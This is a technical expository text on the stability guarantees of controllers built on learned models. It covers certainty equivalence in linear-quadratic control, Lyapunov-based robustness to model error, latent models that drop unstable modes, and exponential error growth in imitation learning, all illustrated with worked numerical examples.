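An engineer who designs a controller on a learned model needs to know that the real machine will not fall over or drift away. As the opening section showed, a bound on return cannot establish this, because a deviation can grow forever at a finite discounted cost. When rewards are bounded, instability can have even less effect on the return. Suppose γ = 0.99 and a robot earns 1 per step within a metre of its target and 0 elsewhere, whether it is two metres away or two kilometres. A poor controller makes every deviation grow by 1% per step. If the robot starts a millimetre off, it leaves the one-metre zone after 695 steps and never returns. The rewards it then misses total only 0.09 after discounting, out of a possible 100, so a policy can be unstable even when its return is within 1 of the best.

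Even a perfect model and an exact planner do not guarantee stability. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) discusses the system x′ = 2x + u with a cost of x² + u² per step. The policy with the lowest discounted cost stabilises this system only if the discount factor γ is above 1/3. At γ = 0.25, the optimal control is u = −0.78x, and the deviation from zero grows by 22% per step. A discount factor this small is unusual, but the threshold can be much higher if instability develops slowly and control is expensive. For x′ = 1.02x + u with a cost of x² + 10,000u² per step, the threshold is 0.976. Under the optimal policy for γ = 0.95, the deviation therefore grows, by 1.4% per step.

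Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, note that finite-sample results in reinforcement learning typically bound the discounted sum of rewards and do not address stability, which needs its own definitions and theorems.

### Three ways to describe stability

In a linear system x′ = Ax + Bu, x is the state vector, u is the control vector, x′ is the next state, and A and B are matrices. Linear feedback u = Kx turns the system into x′ = (A + BK)x. This closed loop is stable exactly when the spectral radius of A + BK, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1. The eigenvalues are the factors that multiply the system's basic modes of motion at each step. With random noise, the state of a stable closed loop never settles completely, but its variance stays bounded.

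The spectral radius describes only the system's long-run behaviour. Suppose x₁′ = 0.5x₁ + 10x₂ and x₂′ = 0.5x₂. The spectral radius is 0.5, but a deviation of 1 in x₂ alone becomes a deviation of 10 in x₁ one step later. x₁ first falls below 1 eight steps after the initial deviation. A machine could break during such a transient, even though the system meets the definition of stability.

Proving that a nonlinear system is stable usually requires a Lyapunov function, a function V of the state that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step of the closed loop. If one exists, the target is asymptotically stable, meaning states that start nearby stay nearby and converge to it. Long and colleagues allow V to rise temporarily, provided a weighted average of its values over the next M steps is below its current value. For x′ = 2x + u, a known one-step certificate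 built from the discounted value function proves stability only for discount factors γ above 0.809. Their two-step version lowers this bound to 0.623, and longer versions approach the true threshold of 1/3.

Incremental stability compares two runs of the same system. It requires constants C ≥ 1 and λ < 1 such that, after t steps,

‖x_t − x′_t‖ ≤ C·λᵗ·‖x₀ − x′₀‖ + C·Σ λ^(t−1−k)·‖u_k − u′_k‖, summed over k = 0, …, t − 1,

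where the primes mark the second run. Differences in the starting state and in the controls fade exponentially. For a fixed sequence of actions, a model's one-step errors therefore cannot grow exponentially along the trajectory, as they could in the earlier examples.

### A small loss up to a threshold

A system with a single state shows how the cost of a model error depends on its size. Suppose

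x′ = 1.2x + u + noise,

where the noise has variance 1. The model has the factor 1.2 right but multiplies u by b̂ instead of 1. A certainty-equivalent controller chooses u = −1.2x/b̂, which makes the predicted next state zero. In reality, the state follows

x′ = 1.2·(1 − 1/b̂)·x + noise.

If the factor in front of x is f, the variance of the state settles at 1/(1 − f²). The best possible variance is 1.

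| Estimated effect b̂ | Factor f | Excess variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −0.012 | 0.015% |
| 0.9 | −0.13 | 1.8% |
| 0.8 | −0.30 | 9.9% |
| 0.6 | −0.80 | 178% |
| 0.55 | −0.98 | about 2,700% |
| 0.545 or less | beyond −1 | infinite |

For small errors, the loss is quadratic because the variance is at its minimum when the model is right. A 1% error therefore causes about a hundredth as much loss as a 10% error. The loss grows without limit as b̂ falls toward 0.545. Below this value, the controller overcorrects so much that each deviation leads to a larger one in the opposite direction.

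The threshold is far from symmetric. If the model overestimates the effect of u, the controller is too weak, but the system stays stable until b̂ reaches 6. The size of an error alone therefore doesn't determine whether the controller keeps the system stable.

### Linear systems with quadratic costs

Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, prove that the same quadratic behaviour holds in any number of dimensions. They consider x′ = Ax + Bu + noise and an average cost per step of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where Q and R are known matrices. The estimates of A and B are each within ε of the truth, measured by the most that the error can stretch a vector of length 1. For small enough ε, the average cost of the certainty-equivalent controller exceeds the optimal cost by at most

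c₂·ε²,

where c₂ depends on the system. Q and R have to be positive definite, so that every deviation and every use of control costs something. Their explicit version of the bound also assumes that the system is controllable, which means that some sequence of controls can take it from any state to any other. With a different bound on how the optimal solution responds to errors in A and B, it is enough that some linear feedback stabilises the system.

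Robust design instead accounts for possible model error when choosing the controller. Mania and colleagues compare their result with a robust method by Dean and colleagues, whose excess cost is at most of order ε. This linear bound is worse for very small errors but applies to larger ones. In earlier experiments by Dean and colleagues, certainty equivalence likewise performed better when the model was accurate, while robust design was safer with moderate errors.

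The scalar system shows how conservative these conditions are. With a cost of x² + u², certainty equivalence tolerates fairly large errors in b̂. Using b̂ = 0.9 raises the cost by 0.4% and b̂ = 0.8 raises it by 1.9%, and the real system stays stable until b̂ falls to about 0.19. But for this system, the general theorem of Mania and colleagues covers errors of at most 0.0005. The condition for the robust guarantee allows errors up to 0.066, about 130 times as large. At an error of 0.01, the robust bound on the excess cost is about 30% of the optimal cost, plus smaller terms. Mania and colleagues chose short formulas over tight constants, so the theorems are better for showing how loss shrinks with error than for judging whether a particular model is good enough.

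With N samples, the error in A and B typically shrinks like 1/√N. The bound on the loss from certainty equivalence therefore shrinks like 1/N, while the bound for robust design shrinks like 1/√N. A hundred times as much data cuts the first bound by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of 10.

The faster rate also helps an agent that learns while it controls the system. Such an agent adds random noise of variance σ² to its controls to make the data informative. Over T steps, the noise adds about Tσ² to the regret, and the model error is about 1/(σ√T). If the loss is linear in the model error, the total regret is of order √T/σ + Tσ², and the best choice of σ gives T^(2/3). If the loss is quadratic, the total is of order 1/σ² + Tσ², and the best choice gives √T. For a million steps, the regret is 10,000 in the linear case and 1,000 in the quadratic case, ignoring constants. An optimistic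 algorithm had already reached √T, but nobody knew how to solve its optimisation problem efficiently. Certainty equivalence with added noise achieves the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, in polynomial time.

### When stabilising takes exponentially many samples

Rates in N hide how large N has to be before the theorems apply. In some systems, this number grows exponentially with the number of states. Suppose a command passes through n stages of a machine before it reaches a part that drifts. Each stage passes on half of what it receives, one step later. The drifting part follows

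z′ = z + s·q + noise,

where q is the output of the last stage, the noise has variance 1, and s is either +1 or −1. The engineer knows everything except s. Without control, z wanders ever further from its target. Any linear feedback that stabilises the system for one value of s makes it unstable for the other.

If test commands cannot exceed 1 in size, they move z by at most 2⁻ⁿ. It takes at least 2.7 × 4ⁿ observations to detect the direction of such a small push through the noise with at most a 5% chance of error for either value of s. This means at least 2.8 million observations for 10 stages and 3 trillion for 20. With 20 stages and commands of at most 1, a model with the wrong s has a TV error below one in a million. But every linear controller that stabilises this model destabilises the real system.

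The difficulty arises because noise does not directly disturb the last stage. If it did, q would often be close to 1 in size, and its effect on z would reveal s within a few steps. Tsiamis and colleagues assume in their basic identification bounds that noise disturbs every state directly, which excludes this example.

### How a Lyapunov function absorbs model error

Most robots are nonlinear, so stability proofs for them usually rely on a Lyapunov function. A function that decreases with room to spare in the model can still decrease in the real system. Suppose that in the model each step reduces V to at most λV, with λ < 1. Suppose also that the real next state is within e of the predicted one, and that V changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then

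V(real next state) ≤ λ·V(current state) + L·e.

Whenever V is above L·e/(1−λ), the right-hand side is smaller than the current value, so V falls. The real system therefore approaches the region where V ≤ L·e/(1−λ). If the model error stays the same size near the target, convergence is guaranteed only to this region. If the error shrinks in proportion to the deviation, the state can converge to the target itself. In the scalar system without noise, let V = |x|. The model predicts that V drops to zero in one step, so the slack is |x|. The error is 1.2·|1/b̂ − 1|·|x|. When b̂ underestimates the true effect, this error is smaller than the slack exactly when b̂ is above 0.545.

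Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, apply this argument to a pole balanced on a simulated cart. The system has four state variables and their latent model has two. They design a linear controller on this model and train a separate network as the Lyapunov function V. They estimate λ = 0.85, L = 25.60 and a model error of e = 0.0183. The error term L·e is therefore 0.47, and V settles at or below about 3.1.

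The guarantee is useful only if this level lies inside the region where the estimates hold. The largest level of V contained in that region was 6.71, so this condition is met. With the same λ and L, it would fail for a model error above 0.039, about twice the estimated error. The general formula is somewhat pessimistic here. Computing the effect of the model error on V directly, instead of multiplying L by e, gave a final level of 1.93.

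The theorem shows only that the latent state becomes small. An encoder that maps four variables to two must give some very different states the same latent state, so a latent state of zero does not prove that the pole is upright. The cart and pole did converge to the target in the simulations, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

### Checking every state in a region

A Lyapunov proof needs the bound on model error to hold at every state in the region, because the closed-loop system may repeatedly return to a single state where the model is wrong. The designer also has to check that the Lyapunov function V decreases sufficiently everywhere under the model, and that the set of states where V is no greater than its starting value lies entirely inside the region.

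For the pole on the cart, the researchers checked the first two conditions on a grid of points, which they say did not rigorously verify stability. A finer grid soon becomes impractical. With 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points, four need 100 million, and 40 need 10⁸⁰. A rigorous check must also bound what happens between the points.

In *Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates*, Pauli and Barreau (2026) train a controller for systems with known equations so that the real closed loop resembles an artificial one whose Lyapunov function decreases by construction. The real system is stable from every starting state if, at every state outside a small ball around the target, the difference between the two closed loops is smaller than the decrease built into the artificial one. Training minimises the average squared difference,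 so this condition still needs to be verified afterwards, even though the equations are known.

Han and colleagues replace the check at every state with an average over recorded runs. Their theorem requires no model and bounds the probability that a system is stable when a Lyapunov candidate decreases on average over M runs of T steps. This probability approaches 1 as M and T grow. But the theorem assumes that the distribution of states converges to a unique stationary distribution at a limited rate. A system whose state grows without bound violates this assumption, so the theorem assumes part of what an engineer would want to prove. The data add evidence that the state converges to the target in particular.

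### Latent models that lose the unstable mode

The encoder in the cart example could have dropped a direction in which the real system is unstable. *Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses* (Lutkus, Lindemann and Tu, 2026) proves which training losses prevent this in linear systems. The encoder is a matrix E that maps the system's state x to the latent state z = Ex, and the controller u = Kz depends only on z.

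Suppose the real system is

x₁′ = 1.1x₁ + u and x₂′ = 0.5x₂ + u,

and the latent state has one dimension. An encoder that keeps only x₂ gives the latent model z′ = 0.5z + u, which predicts z perfectly over any number of steps. But no controller based on z can stabilise x₁, because x₁ grows by 10% per step and never affects z. An encoder that keeps only x₁ predicts its latent state equally well and leads to a stable closed loop. A loss that only compares predicted with encoded latent states is zero for both.

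Lutkus and colleagues show that this problem is general. Under mild conditions on the dimensions and eigenvalues, the latent-prediction loss has a global minimiser that drops an unstable mode, whatever the length of the predictions. This can happen even when the latent state has more dimensions than there are unstable modes. Adding a regulariser, a term that stops the encoder from mapping everything to zero, does not help, because the faulty encoder satisfies it perfectly. The theorem does not rule out good minimisers, so training may still find one by luck.

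Training a decoder to reconstruct the full state from the predicted latent state fixes this. In the example, suppose both variables start with variance 1 and there is no control. The mean squared reconstruction error over steps 0 to 40 is 0.03 for the encoder that keeps x₁, because the lost x₂ fades, and 288 for the encoder that keeps x₂ and loses the growing x₁. In general, the error from discarding stable modes shrinks like 1/T when averaged over T steps, while the error from missing an unstable mode does not shrink.

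A latent controller is sure to work if three conditions hold:

- every mode that the encoder discards dies out without control;
- the discarded part of the state never influences the latent state;
- no latent dimension is redundant.

A gain K then stabilises the latent model exactly when it stabilises the real system. Minimising the reconstruction loss over a long enough horizon, together with a latent-prediction loss and a regulariser, makes the three conditions hold only approximately, so a gain that stabilises the latent model may not stabilise the real system. The theorem therefore uses the gain that minimises the largest factor by which the latent closed loop can amplify disturbances, subject to a limit on the gain's size. If the latent-prediction loss and the regulariser have large enough weights, this gain stabilises the real system. The guarantee also holds for finite data if the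 number of recorded runs exceeds a constant times the number of state variables plus T times the number of controls, plus a term for the confidence level.

Reconstructing a single step is not always enough. Lutkus and colleagues construct systems with two state variables in which the stable variable strongly affects the unstable one. This effect dominates the loss over one step, whereas the unstable variable's sustained growth becomes visible only over several. If the effect is strong enough, no gain stabilises both the learned latent model and the real system. For these systems, their general theorem requires a horizon that grows with the eighth power of the effect's strength, although two steps were enough in their numerical example.

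### The flexible arm

Lutkus and colleagues tested these results on a simulated one-metre flexible arm that must balance upright. The arm has 20 sections and 40 state variables, but only one unstable bending mode, in which small deviations double about every 0.3 seconds. They trained two neural latent models on 2,000 runs of two seconds each, one with the reconstruction loss and one with the latent-prediction loss alone, and designed a linear controller on each model. The first model's controller brought the arm upright from a position in which its tip was 70 centimetres to the side. With the second model's controller, the arm hit the ground within 0.46 seconds. The first model had an unstable eigenvalue almost identical to the real one, whereas all the second model's eigenvalues were stable.

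A larger test used linear models with four latent dimensions to represent the linearised arm. The models were trained on the exact expected loss, with eight random initialisations for each of five regularisers.

| Steps reconstructed | Stabilising controllers out of 40 |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 5 or 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 39 |
| 40 | 39 |

The latent-prediction loss failed with nearly every regulariser, even though the researchers chose the regulariser's weight to favour this loss. The main exception was SIGReg, which pushes the encoded states towards a normal distribution. Applied to the states along the recorded runs, it gave stabilising controllers for all eight initialisations at horizons from 2 to 20 steps, and for five of the eight at 40 steps. The theorem allows for such successes, but they depended on the choice of regulariser and its weight, so an engineer could not count on them.

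Longer horizons can also make results worse. When Lutkus and colleagues fitted a linear model to the nonlinear arm, the relative error in its unstable eigenvalue rose from 0.7% at 20 steps to 6% at 40 steps. By then the arm had fallen over in about half of the recorded runs, and a linear model cannot describe a fall. The encoder still captured the unstable mode, but the controller failed even on the linearised arm. Neural models did not have this problem at 40 steps. The stability theorem covers neither the nonlinear arm nor the neural models.

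The theorem also assumes that training finds a global minimum. In a version of the arm with three unstable modes, none of 320 training runs from standard random starting values captured all three. All 320 runs succeeded when the latent dynamics were initialised to grow at the rate observed in the data and held fixed for the first 500 training steps.

### Exponential errors when imitating an expert

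Even a stable system can become unstable under a learned policy. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, consider a learner that sees an expert's recorded states and actions, does not know the dynamics, and can't experiment. They construct a family of smooth, deterministic systems that are incrementally stable both without control and under the expert's control. Some algorithm can match the expert's actions on the expert's own states with an average error of order ε. But for any algorithm that returns a simple policy, there is a system in the family where the error in execution is at least of order

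1.05ᴴ·ε

after H steps, up to a fixed cap. The growth factor is 132 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200. A simple policy here is one whose average action depends smoothly on the current state alone, plus noise that does not depend on the state.

A motor that may be wired backwards could follow either x′ = 0.5x + u or x′ = 0.5x − u. The expert uses u = −x in the first system and u = x in the second, so the deviation x halves and changes sign at each step in both. Both systems are also stable without control. But if the learner uses u = −x in the second system, the deviation grows by 50% per step. The expert's recorded actions would reveal the wiring in this example, but in the construction of Simchowitz and colleagues, the expert's data leave the right choice uncertain. Doing nothing would be stable there but would not imitate the expert, and any simple policy that imitates the expert well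 destabilises one of the possible systems.

The lower bound applies to every algorithm that learns only from the expert's data, including one that fits a transition model to these data and then uses it to plan a simple policy. The problem is coverage, as with the untried lane at the fork, but this case is unusual because expert data have the best possible coverage coefficient for the expert's own policy.

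Some learned models could avoid exponential errors despite this result. If the dynamics were known, the learner could consider only policies that stabilise them. For a policy that makes the closed loop incrementally stable with constants C and λ, the execution error is at most C·(2 + L_π)/(1−λ) times the error on the expert's states, where L_π bounds how fast the action changes with the state. With C = 2, λ = 0.9 and L_π = 1, this factor is 60 for any horizon. A transition model learned from broader data could replace the known dynamics if it were accurate enough to identify which policies stabilise the real system.

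The lower bound also depends on the kind of policy. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that action chunking prevents exponential errors if the system is stable without control. With action chunking, the policy chooses a sequence of actions and carries it out without feedback from the state. If the sequences are long enough, the system's stability removes deviations before feedback can amplify them.

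Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the system may be unstable without control, no kind of policy learned from the expert's recordings alone can avoid exponential errors. Zhang and colleagues therefore add random noise to the expert's actions during some demonstrations, so that the recordings show how the expert recovers from small deviations. The noise need not excite every direction of the state space. It excites the directions in which the learner's errors can grow, and the expert's responses there are enough to prevent exponential growth.
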